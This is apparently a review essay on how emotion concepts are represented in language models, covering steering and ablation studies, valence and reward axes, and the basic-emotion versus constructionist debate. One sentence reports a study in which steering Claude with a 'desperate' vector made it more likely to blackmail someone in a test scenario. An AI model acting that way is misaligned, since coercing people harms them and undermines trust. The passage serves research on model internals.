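The emotion list, stories and ratings in these two studies are all in English. An emotion word with no close English equivalent can't appear on the list, so the results can't show where a model would place it. Reichman and colleagues tested texts in other languages, but they started from synthetic sentences and broad emotion labels.

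Choosing a layer after seeing the results can make a weak match look real. With about 170 emotions and no true relationship, the best of ten unrelated layers would typically reach a correlation of about 0.15, positive or negative. The arousal peaks of 0.20 and 0.21 on Apertus's stories are not far above that. Neighbouring layers are similar, so searching 30 or 40 of them inflates the result less than searching that many unrelated ones would. The valence peaks above 0.7 are far too high to be explained by the choice of layer.

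A permutation test can correct for the search across layers if researchers take the highest correlation across all layers after each shuffle. They then compare the real peak with these shuffled peaks, rather than with shuffled correlations from a single layer.

### Checks for a sound study

- Use texts from at least two sources, one of them human, and collect two separate samples from each.
- Give every emotion the same topics, and check that two halves of the stories produce nearly the same arrangement.
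- Balance the list across pleasant, unpleasant, activated and calm emotions, then repeat the analysis with near-synonyms merged.
- Run the same analysis on word counts or the embedding table.
- Fix the layer, token position, instructions and method of subtraction in advance, and publish the results for every layer.
- Correlate each human rating with several components, and test any fitted axis on emotions left out of the fit.
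- Use more than one set of human ratings, and state how many emotions they share with the list.
- Report numerical precision and anisotropy.

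## Does the model use these axes?

Adding an emotion vector to a model's hidden states changes what the model writes and which options it chooses. It is less clear how much the model relies on these vectors without this intervention. Correlations with human ratings can't show this, because a valence axis could match the ratings without affecting the later layers.

Researchers test for such effects in two ways. Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state h while the model runs:

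h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction, with the same subtraction as in the cleaning step for emotion vectors.

Steering and ablation can both mislead. Strong steering can produce hidden states that ordinary text never would, so an effect doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Ablating a direction that the model does use can leave behaviour unchanged if the model holds the same information elsewhere. Both tests also need a comparison with random directions, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

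### Steering around the valence–arousal plane

Sun and colleagues steered in 12 directions around the plane of their fitted axes, using 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as factual questions and story openings. A separate program, trained on human ratings of text, scored the valence and arousal of the replies from 1 to 5. Unsteered replies averaged 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal.

| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
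|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calmer | Negligible | −0.16 |

Valence steering works about equally well in both directions, but arousal steering is three times as effective upwards as downwards. A likely reason is that the 27 emotions used to fit the arousal axis include very few calm ones, so its calm end is poorly defined. Lack of room on the scale doesn't explain the difference, since an average of 3.29 leaves more room below than above.

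Steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, and Warriner's word ratings show a similar pattern. But steering towards pleasantness raised arousal more than twice as much as steering away from it, while the human pattern is nearly symmetrical. Part of the resemblance may come from the scoring program, which was trained on human ratings.

Arousal steering leaves valence unchanged, but a push towards pleasantness raises arousal almost exactly as much as a push along the arousal axis does. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the two axes control separable properties therefore holds only for arousal steering.

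Human raters have confirmed that steering changes the tone of a model's text. Choi and Weber asked Llama 3 70B to write one sentence while they steered it towards joy or anger, and three people rated the sentences without knowing which emotion had been used. On a scale from 1 to 10, valence averaged 7.29 for joy and 1.08 for anger. But the anger sentences scored only 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, and about 40 percent of their recognisable words were expletives. The raters were mostly judging garbled swearing, so their ratings are weak evidence that the model wrote something angry in the ordinary sense.

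*Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that subtracting a direction derived from good news shifted 70 to 84 percent of neutral prompts towards negative valence in three small models. Adding the direction raised the average valence score in every model.

All these results could arise simply because emotion vectors directly raise the probability of related words, as Sofroniew and colleagues found. The vector for *sad*, for example, favours *grief*, *tears* and *lonely*. A direction that favours sad words will produce sad text even if it plays no part in how the model processes a situation. Choices between options are a better test because the answer is a single letter with no emotional tone.

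### The preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

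They then measured the activation of each emotion vector on the words describing each activity. Activation of the *blissful* vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and that of the *hostile* vector at −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered the model with each of 35 emotion vectors in turn, but only on the words of one half. Steering with *blissful* raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and *hostile* lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with its rival before steering would win about 77 percent of the time with *blissful* and 15 percent with *hostile*. These effects are large, though 212 points is far less than the gap between two of the activities, formatting tables and being trusted.

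Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference. So the vectors that best predicted Claude's choices generally also changed them most. This is much stronger evidence than a single successful vector would be, because a general disruption from steering would not rank the vectors in the same order as their original correlations.

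A single shared axis could explain the result, with each emotion vector affecting preference according to how far it points along that axis. Valence is the obvious candidate, but Anthropic did not test it directly. The philosopher Iwan Williams points out in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers steered with vectors for particular emotions and never along PC1. The steering may also have changed how Claude read the descriptions of the activities, much as adding the word "delightful" to them would.

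### A valence direction and later choices

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested a general valence direction and ruled out any effect of wording. They computed the direction by subtracting the average hidden state for passages about four unpleasant feelings from the average for four pleasant ones. The pleasant feelings included serenity and relief, which are calmer than unpleasant ones such as distress and dread, so the direction probably includes some arousal as well.

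Each model wrote, without steering, short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had the model process the same text again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses later.

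In five of the seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Random directions had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so the steering wasn't just making one name more likely to appear.

The most useful evidence comes from saved versions of OLMo 2 32B at different stages of training. The valence direction was almost the same at every stage, with cosines close to 1, but it had hardly any effect on the base model's choices. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hollowell found that instruction tuning barely changed the geometry of emotions in Gemma 2, but the OLMo result suggests that such training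 can greatly change how the geometry affects a model's choices.

### When removing a direction changes nothing

Steering along a direction can greatly change a model's behavior even when the model can do without that direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose. The probe gives a preference direction rather than an emotion axis, but the same problem applies to both. When the direction was added to the first task's words and subtracted from the second's, the model chose the first task about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 1 percent. Yet removing the direction left 98 to 99 percent of the model's choices unchanged.

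This is probably because other directions carry enough of the same information. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference direction did. The researchers suggest that this happens because random removal disturbs some of the directions the model uses. Random removal may also have changed the hidden states more, since the researchers matched the lengths of the directions but not the size of the change.

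A probe that predicts preferences accurately may not steer them well either. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.946, but steering moved the choice by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen trial used just ten pairs of tasks, so it shows only that one model's results may not carry over to another.

### Removing the emotion directions

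The most careful ablation of emotion directions so far had small effects. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They extracted vectors for eight emotions from GoEmotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant. Together, these vectors span at most seven dimensions.

A classifier trained only on positions along these vectors labeled tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91 percent accuracy, only about 3 points below one that used the whole hidden state, so the information is easy to read. To test whether the models use it, the researchers removed the emotion dimensions at one layer and asked the models to label 600 tweets from the TweetEval collection.

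| What they removed | Accuracy, 0.5B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Seven random dimensions | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The emotion dimensions, completely | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| The emotion dimensions, matched in size to random removal | 84.0% | 85.9% |

Removing the emotion dimensions completely changes the hidden states far more than removing random dimensions does, so the effects on accuracy can't be compared directly. Emotion removal took away 4.66 percent of the hidden states' squared length in the smaller model and 8.10 percent in the larger, against 0.77 and 0.35 percent for random removal. Khan and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet until the two changes were equal in size. Emotion removal then lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger.

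The same matched test on sentences from film reviews gave extra losses of 0.66 and 0.57 points. Running eight comparisons in all raised the risk of a false positive. After correction for this, the effects on tweets were still significant, though barely so for the larger model, but none of the effects on film reviews was.

The matched test is weaker evidence against the model using the emotion directions than it seems, because it removes only part of the emotional component. Squared length grows with the square of the amount removed, so the test took out about √(0.77/4.66), or 41 percent, of that component in the smaller model and about 21 percent in the larger. A model could rely heavily on these directions and still work after losing a fifth of the component. A fairer control for complete removal would be to remove seven non-emotional dimensions, such as those for topic or style, that account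 for just as much of the hidden state.

Even a large effect would not show that the models use emotion representations to classify sentiment. The emotion dimensions contain 41 to 67 percent of the squared length of a direction fitted to positive and negative labels, so removing them also removes much of the models' general representation of good and bad. Tigges and colleagues' ablation had a much larger effect, but it targeted sentiment itself at every layer.

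Khan and colleagues also tried steering with a valence direction built from the eight vectors. It affected sentiment more than any of 50 random directions did, but only after they had removed the main pattern of variation in neutral text. A raw emotion vector can therefore seem useless because something unrelated to emotion dominates it.

### An axis derived from reward

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied valence by starting with reward instead of emotional text. They trained language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small penalty for each step. They derived one vector from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the penalty.

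The reward and penalty vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the penalty vector aligned with negative emotion concepts. Williams reports that the two vectors fall on opposite sides of an emotion PC1 like Anthropic's, with reward on the pleasant side. Vectors extracted in the same way before the maze training did not show this pattern.

How closely the reward axis matches PC1 depends on the measure. Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between them, which puts them about 83 degrees apart. The reward axis could still rank emotions perfectly by valence. If the part of it that doesn't lie along PC1 is at right angles to every emotion vector, each emotion's position on the reward axis is exactly 0.12 times its position on PC1, and the two sets of positions correlate at 1. A high correlation would mean that the reward axis includes valence, even though the low cosine means that most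 of the axis is something else.

Steering with the penalty vector made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers and get stuck correcting themselves on mathematics problems. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked on models that had never seen the maze, so the training had used a direction that already existed. Han and colleagues interpret this direction as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. Reward may not be essential, since most of the effects remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples.

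### Is it the psychologists' valence?

Progress towards a goal is related to pleasantness, but one can change without the other. Williams gives the example of a chess player who calmly follows how a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure. People can also grow more anxious as they get closer to what they want. A direction that represents progress would affect confidence and persistence much as Han and colleagues observed, whether or not it corresponded to valence.

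Williams argues more generally that the experiments don't separate valence from preferences, judgements of value, or beliefs about what someone else feels. Berg and Kaiser's results illustrate the last problem. In three models, steering on passages about visits by a person called Maya shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering on passages about its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08. The models seem to have treated the steered quality as a fact about the zone. That is closer to Osgood's evaluation, which applies to anything people can call good or bad, than to the pleasantness of a person's own state.

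Particular emotions also have effects that valence can't explain. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. Steering with *desperate* made blackmail more likely, while steering with *happy* or *sad* made it less likely. If only valence mattered, *sad* would have had the same effect as *desperate*, since both are negative.

Steering and ablation can provide evidence that a direction affects behaviour, which correlations with ratings can't. They don't show that the direction is the dimension psychologists describe, because preference, goal progress or general goodness could produce many of the same effects. A more specific test would be to steer Gemma 2 along Hollowell's published PC1, then by the same amount along PC2, PC3 and the preference and reward directions. If PC1 is valence, steering along it should change how pleasant the model judges a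 situation to be even when the goal, the outcome and the model's own choice stay the same.

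## Can this evidence decide between basic-emotion and constructionist theories?

The geometry of emotion in language models does little to decide between basic-emotion and constructionist theories, because both can explain why a system that learns from human text would arrange emotions roughly as people do. The theories disagree about where human emotions come from, but the people who wrote the training text already had those emotions, whatever their origin.

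### Two arguments from the same models

A constructionist can argue as follows:

1. A language model has no body, no face and no evolved emotion circuits. It learns from text.
2. Its emotion vectors still reproduce much of the structure of human emotion concepts, including a strong valence axis and recognisable groups for anger, fear and joy.
3. If a system can learn a structure from text alone, text is sufficient to convey that structure.
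4. Language is therefore sufficient to convey much of the structure of human emotion concepts.

A language model provides no direct evidence that people learn their emotion concepts this way, or that they use those concepts to make their emotions.

A basic-emotion theorist can reply:

1. Suppose anger, fear and a few other emotions are distinct biological kinds, each with its own typical causes, expressions and actions.
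2. People who have these emotions write about them, so text about fear differs consistently from text about anger.
3. A model that learns to predict this text will pick up those differences.
4. The model will therefore acquire a similar structure, although it shares none of the biology.

Both arguments can be sound, because language can convey a structure that biology created. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) compares emotion with colour. People born blind know fairly well which colours are alike, purely from how others talk about them. Li and colleagues use this to support the constructionist view that language can teach emotion concepts. But the similarities blind people learn depend on the cone cells of the sighted people who describe them, so the comparison fits the basic-emotion reply at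 least as well.

However, emotion categories learned from culture would also shape what people write, so a basic-emotion theorist can't treat a model's anger and fear groups as evidence that anger and fear are biological kinds.

### How probable is the geometry under each theory?

A finding favours one theory over another only if that theory made it more probable. Write C for constructionism, B for basic-emotion theory and G for the observed geometry. Bayes' rule gives

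P(C | G) / P(B | G) = [P(G | C) / P(G | B)] × [P(C) / P(B)]

If valence is 90 percent likely to be the main axis under both basic-emotion and constructionist theories, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding that valence is the main axis doesn't change the relative odds of the two theories.

The probabilities are hard to set because neither theory is about text. Basic-emotion theory needs a further assumption about how faithfully writing preserves the boundaries between biological kinds. Suppose that, under this theory, loose, overlapping groups have a 10 percent chance of appearing if writing preserves the boundaries and an 80 percent chance if it blurs them. If we treat the two cases as equally likely, the overall probability is 45 percent. If the probability under constructionism is 80 percent, someone who started out undecided should move to 64 percent in favour of constructionism, compared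 with 89 percent if they knew that writing preserved the boundaries. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how uncertainty about the text weakens the evidence.

The next table gives rough judgements of how well each theory predicts the main findings. It includes the view that two axes are enough and the view that emotion has many dimensions.

| Finding | Basic emotions | Constructionism | Two axes | Many dimensions |
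|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence is usually the main axis | Likely | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Sadness has no group of its own | Less likely | Likely | Likely | Less likely |
| Reddit comments divide best into positive and negative | Less likely | Likely | Very likely | Less likely |
| Two components leave 60 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 27B | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Very likely |
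| Languages arrange emotions somewhat differently | Possible | Very likely | Possible | Possible |

The second and third rows favour constructionism only slightly, because k-means can split a real group and short comments are a poor record of the emotions behind them. The fourth row is evidence against the two-axis view, but it doesn't favour either basic-emotion or constructionist theories. Constructionists accept two broad axes with finer distinctions that people learn, and Cowen and Keltner's 27 categories could be innate or learned, so the number of dimensions is weak evidence about where emotions come from.

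Li and colleagues also found a problem for the two-axis view in human data. They had 61 people judge the similarity of the 27 GoEmotions categories and compared the judgements with ratings of 14 attributes. Valence helped explain which emotions people considered alike, but arousal did not reliably do so. This may again be because the list contains few calm emotions.

### Evidence from the world's languages

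The last row of the table depends partly on Jackson and colleagues' study of shared words for 24 emotion concepts. The similarity they found between neighbouring language families fits constructionism. But words also spread between neighbours, so a basic-emotion theorist would expect some of the same pattern even if everyone's emotions were identical.

The separation by valence and activation, which is the universal part of the result, is harder to attribute to basic emotions. If Ekman's six emotions were the strongest natural divisions, we might have expected them to stand out instead.

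*Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (2023) identifies four especially central emotion concepts: "good", "want", "bad" and "love". None is on Ekman's list. The absence of anger and fear is still compatible with basic-emotion theory's claim that they are separate kinds, because a concept becomes a hub by sharing words with many others. Broad concepts such as "good" do this easily, whereas a sharply distinct emotion should share few words.

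### Silencing emotion knowledge in a model

Li and colleagues, including the prominent constructionist Kristen Lindquist, ran an experiment designed to address this dispute directly. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words, and asked whether its knowledge of emotion concepts helps it infer emotions from text.

The task was to say whether a Reddit comment expressed a given emotion. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a short prompt of artificial tokens, which need not be readable, for each of the 27 emotions. Accuracy ranged from 68 percent for realization to 96 percent for gratitude, and tended to be higher for emotions that human raters agreed on more (a correlation of 0.80).

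They then had people rate the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: valence, arousal, similarity to six typical facial expressions, and six appraisals of the event. For each attribute, they looked for artificial neurons whose activity differed between emotions in the same way as the ratings did. Finally, they set those neurons to zero while the model did the task.

Silencing the 4,000 neurons most closely related to an attribute, about 11 percent of the total, reduced accuracy more than silencing 4,000 random neurons did. Silencing at least some numbers of neurons had a significant effect for 12 of the 14 attributes. The exceptions were similarity to a disgusted face and how much the emotion concerns oneself. Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is "sufficient, at least in principle" to tell emotions apart in context.

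The experiment is good evidence that the model uses information that distinguishes emotions, but weaker evidence that it uses these particular attributes. The researchers chose neurons that responded differently to different emotions, while many of the random neurons may not have distinguished emotions. A better control would silence neurons that distinguish emotions equally well but don't match any human rating. The prompts were also trained on human labels, so the model did not have to find the boundaries between emotions on its own.

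Attributes that mattered more in people's similarity judgements also tended to matter more in the model, with an average correlation of 0.47. The reported significance is extremely high, but the test counts the 27 emotion tasks as independent, even though they share one model and the same 14 human scores. A single correlation of 0.47 across 14 attributes would not be significant by the usual standard.

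Li and colleagues also found no sign that the 27 emotions fell into separate types according to how much they depended on these neurons, and suggest that a single mechanism may handle them all. They tested for more than one peak in a distribution of only 27 values, so they could easily have missed a real division. A language model could also use one mechanism to process text about emotions even if people have separate biological mechanisms for having them.

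### From concepts to experience

Proving that language can teach emotion concepts would not show whether people need language to have emotions. A person could learn everything about seasickness from books, but sailors would still get seasick without a word for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether emotional feelings are rooted in language.

Evidence that language is necessary has to come from studies of people. *Embodied language of emotions* (Giraud, Marelli and Nava, 2023) summarises two that constructionists often cite. In one, Lindquist and colleagues tested people with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of concepts. The patients could still tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, but they no longer spontaneously distinguished anger, fear, disgust and sadness. In the other, Maria Gendron and colleagues temporarily made a word such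 as *anger* less accessible to healthy people, which changed how they processed an angry face.

Both results are more likely if concepts help people perceive emotions. But both studies tested how people perceive other people's faces. A patient who can't recognise fear in a photograph might still be afraid of a fire, so a basic-emotion theorist can accept the findings and deny that they concern emotion itself.

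Giraud and colleagues came closer to measuring felt emotion. They telephoned 126 Italians, of whom 95 were blind or partially sighted, and asked where in the body they felt each of 15 emotions. They then compared the answers with the similarity between each emotion word and each body-part word in Italian word vectors. The correlation was 0.29 for sighted people, 0.38 for people blind from birth, 0.37 for people who became blind later and 0.40 for partially sighted people.

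The researchers suggest that blind people rely more on language to make up for missing visual information. Their second analysis, which allowed for repeated emotions and body parts, supported this only for people blind from birth. The groups' answers correlated with one another above 0.79, far more than any group's answers correlated with the word vectors. So most of what the groups have in common must come from something these simple vectors miss, such as their bodies or other information in language. Constructionism allows for both, since it says people make emotions partly from bodily feeling.

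Brain recordings also suggest that people's emotion words have connections to the body that a text-only model lacks. *More than labels* (Lee and Satpute, 2024) found that activity in the primary somatosensory areas, which process touch and other bodily sensations, helped to distinguish emotion words. Lee and Satpute consider this consistent with constructionist theories in which words help to form emotion concepts. The finding also suggests that people learn or store those concepts partly through the body, so a model may arrive at a similar arrangement of emotions in a different way.

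### What emotion researchers make of the models

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* (2026), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust hopes that language models can help researchers understand what emotions do. Rust compares this with linguistics, where many researchers used to think that language depends on an innate mental template, and some reconsidered when models could use language without one.

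The parallel with grammar is weaker for the question of where emotions come from. A model that writes grammatical sentences does what linguists want to explain, so it shows that this performance doesn't require an innate template, and it might show that grammar doesn't require one either. A model that arranges emotion words sensibly reproduces people's descriptions of emotion, so it can't show that fear doesn't require evolved circuits.

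In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to treating Claude's consistent emotion vectors as evidence of distinct emotional states. Human brain studies have not found one consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and the same emotion looks different across people and situations. Goldenberg and Gross think a consistent fear vector looks more like learned knowledge of what *fear* means than like an emotional process.

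I think they are right about what the vector represents, but its consistency is weaker evidence than they suggest. Each vector is an average over many stories, and any collection of stories has an average, however varied. Constructionists expect such averages too. Measuring how much the hidden states for individual fear stories differ from one another would give a closer comparison with the brain.

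Researchers also dispute whether the two theories are rivals. *Beyond Right and Wrong* argues that they address different features of emotion and can complement each other. Van Heijst and colleagues proposed that basic-emotion theory explains how the body regulates itself, while constructionism explains feelings. Barrett and 15 co-authors responded in 2025 with *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling*, whose subtitle rejects that limited role. If the theories answer different questions, no emotion geometry could decide between them. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* describes a related difficulty: a memory test has right and wrong answers, but researchers have no such standard for subjective experience.

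### Models trained on different languages

A more discriminating experiment would test a case where the theories predict different results. Suppose one language has separate words for anger and sadness while another uses a single word for both. Researchers could train a model on each language and test both models on situations described without emotion words. If the categories come mainly from vocabulary, the model trained on the language with a single word should separate angry from sad situations less clearly. If they come from biological kinds that shape what people do and write, the two models should separate them about equally well.

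Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. They gave phrases such as "I feel joy" for 271 emotions to existing RoBERTa models trained separately on English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each emotion, they listed its distances to the others in each model, then correlated the lists. They also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on many languages.

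| Language | Match with English, separate models | Match with English, multilingual model | Match between its own model and the multilingual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The last column shows that two models can differ considerably even on the same language, so the large differences between languages in the first column may not be due to language alone. For Spanish, the match is 0.22 when both the language and the model change, and 0.32 when only the model changes. The gap is larger for Japanese. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the separate models also had different training data. Training two models independently for each language would show how much of the difference is due to language.

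The researchers machine-translated an English list of emotions into the other languages. The list therefore left out concepts with no English name, which would be among the most useful for this test.

Ries, Deas and McKeown found subtler differences in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*. They ran personal narratives in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin through three multilingual models, using the 200 most common emotion terms in each language, and compared the similarities between terms with Jackson and colleagues' networks. In all three models, similarity to the Indo-European network, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, was greater for the three European languages than for Mandarin (p = 0.01 to 0.03).

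They also examined frustration, which earlier research had found to be closer to anger in English than in Spanish or French. The nearest terms to *frustrated* included *angry* in every model, while the Spanish lists contained more words for discouragement and distress. The French result is less clear than they suggest, because *furieux* (furious) was among the five nearest terms in all three models.

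The languages also had much in common. After the researchers corrected for the general tendency of words from the same language to be similar, 61 to 81 percent of translation pairs fell in the same group in the middle layers, compared with the 16 to 21 percent expected by chance. Constructionism predicts shared groups with local differences, but a basic-emotion theorist can explain them as common biology plus differences in word use. Some of the agreement may also come from training, since each model learned all four languages together.

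A cleaner experiment would train one small model on an English corpus and another on a copy in which a single invented word replaces every word for anger or sadness. Researchers could then compare how well the two models separate angry situations from sad ones. Because only the vocabulary would differ, the result would show whether labels shape the concepts of a system that learns from text. Extending that conclusion to human emotion would require a matching result in people.

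### Removing the emotion words

Constructionists often say that emotion words group together instances of an emotion that otherwise have little in common. If so, a model trained on text without emotion words should still learn to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but have more trouble with finer categories, much like patients with semantic dementia. Basic-emotion theory predicts that the model would still distinguish fear from anger, because their causes and the actions they lead to would still be in the text.

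Researchers have removed emotion words from their test texts. Keeman's 96 vignettes contain none, but *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), which introduces a new collection of such vignettes, describes 96 as too few for many further analyses. In *World Properties without World Models*, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the score for identifying emotions from averaged word vectors by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

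These results show that emotional information remains in the other words. They don't test the constructionist prediction, because the models and word vectors had already learned from text full of emotion words. A model might connect "urn" with "grief" only because it had often seen the two words together. Testing the prediction would require removing emotion words from the text before training.

Even then, the result would be easier to interpret if the finer categories disappeared than if they survived. Their disappearance would support the idea that these categories depend on words, at least for a system that learns from text. If they survived, a constructionist could reply that the writers had already sorted their experiences into these categories and chosen what to describe accordingly.

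### Variation within one emotion

Construction theories predict that instances of one emotion vary widely. *Too Categorical to be Human* bears on this prediction, although it used appraisals instead of hidden states. The models separated emotions more sharply than people did and varied less within each one. They also agreed with one another about an emotion more closely than random groups of people did.

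This makes the models appear to fit basic-emotion theory better than people do. It also limits the constructionist argument from language, because the models have learned the categories without the variety that constructionists consider essential. The comparison is imperfect, however, because each model is a single respondent, whereas the human ratings combine different people. Some of the human spread therefore comes from differences between people rather than between one person's experiences of fear.

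The study also followed OLMo 3 7B, an open model, through its training. Variation within each emotion was low from the start. Separation between emotions was at first even lower than in people, and rose most after a middle stage of training on text rich in reasoning. If models had sharp categories simply because ordinary writing reflects biological kinds of emotion, those categories should have appeared during the first stage. But models at that stage are often bad at answering questions, which could make their emotions look less distinct than they are internally.

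Running the test on hidden states would avoid that problem. Anthropic's design pairs each emotion with 100 topics, so researchers could make a separate fear vector for each topic and measure how similar they are. They could then check whether the vector for fear of losing a scholarship is closer to the one for fear of an intruder or the one for anger about losing the scholarship. A strong common direction for fear across topics would fit basic-emotion theory better, while vectors that varied more with the situation than with the emotion would fit constructionism better. The topics would need to be described in similar words for every emotion, because a common direction could otherwise come from shared vocabulary.
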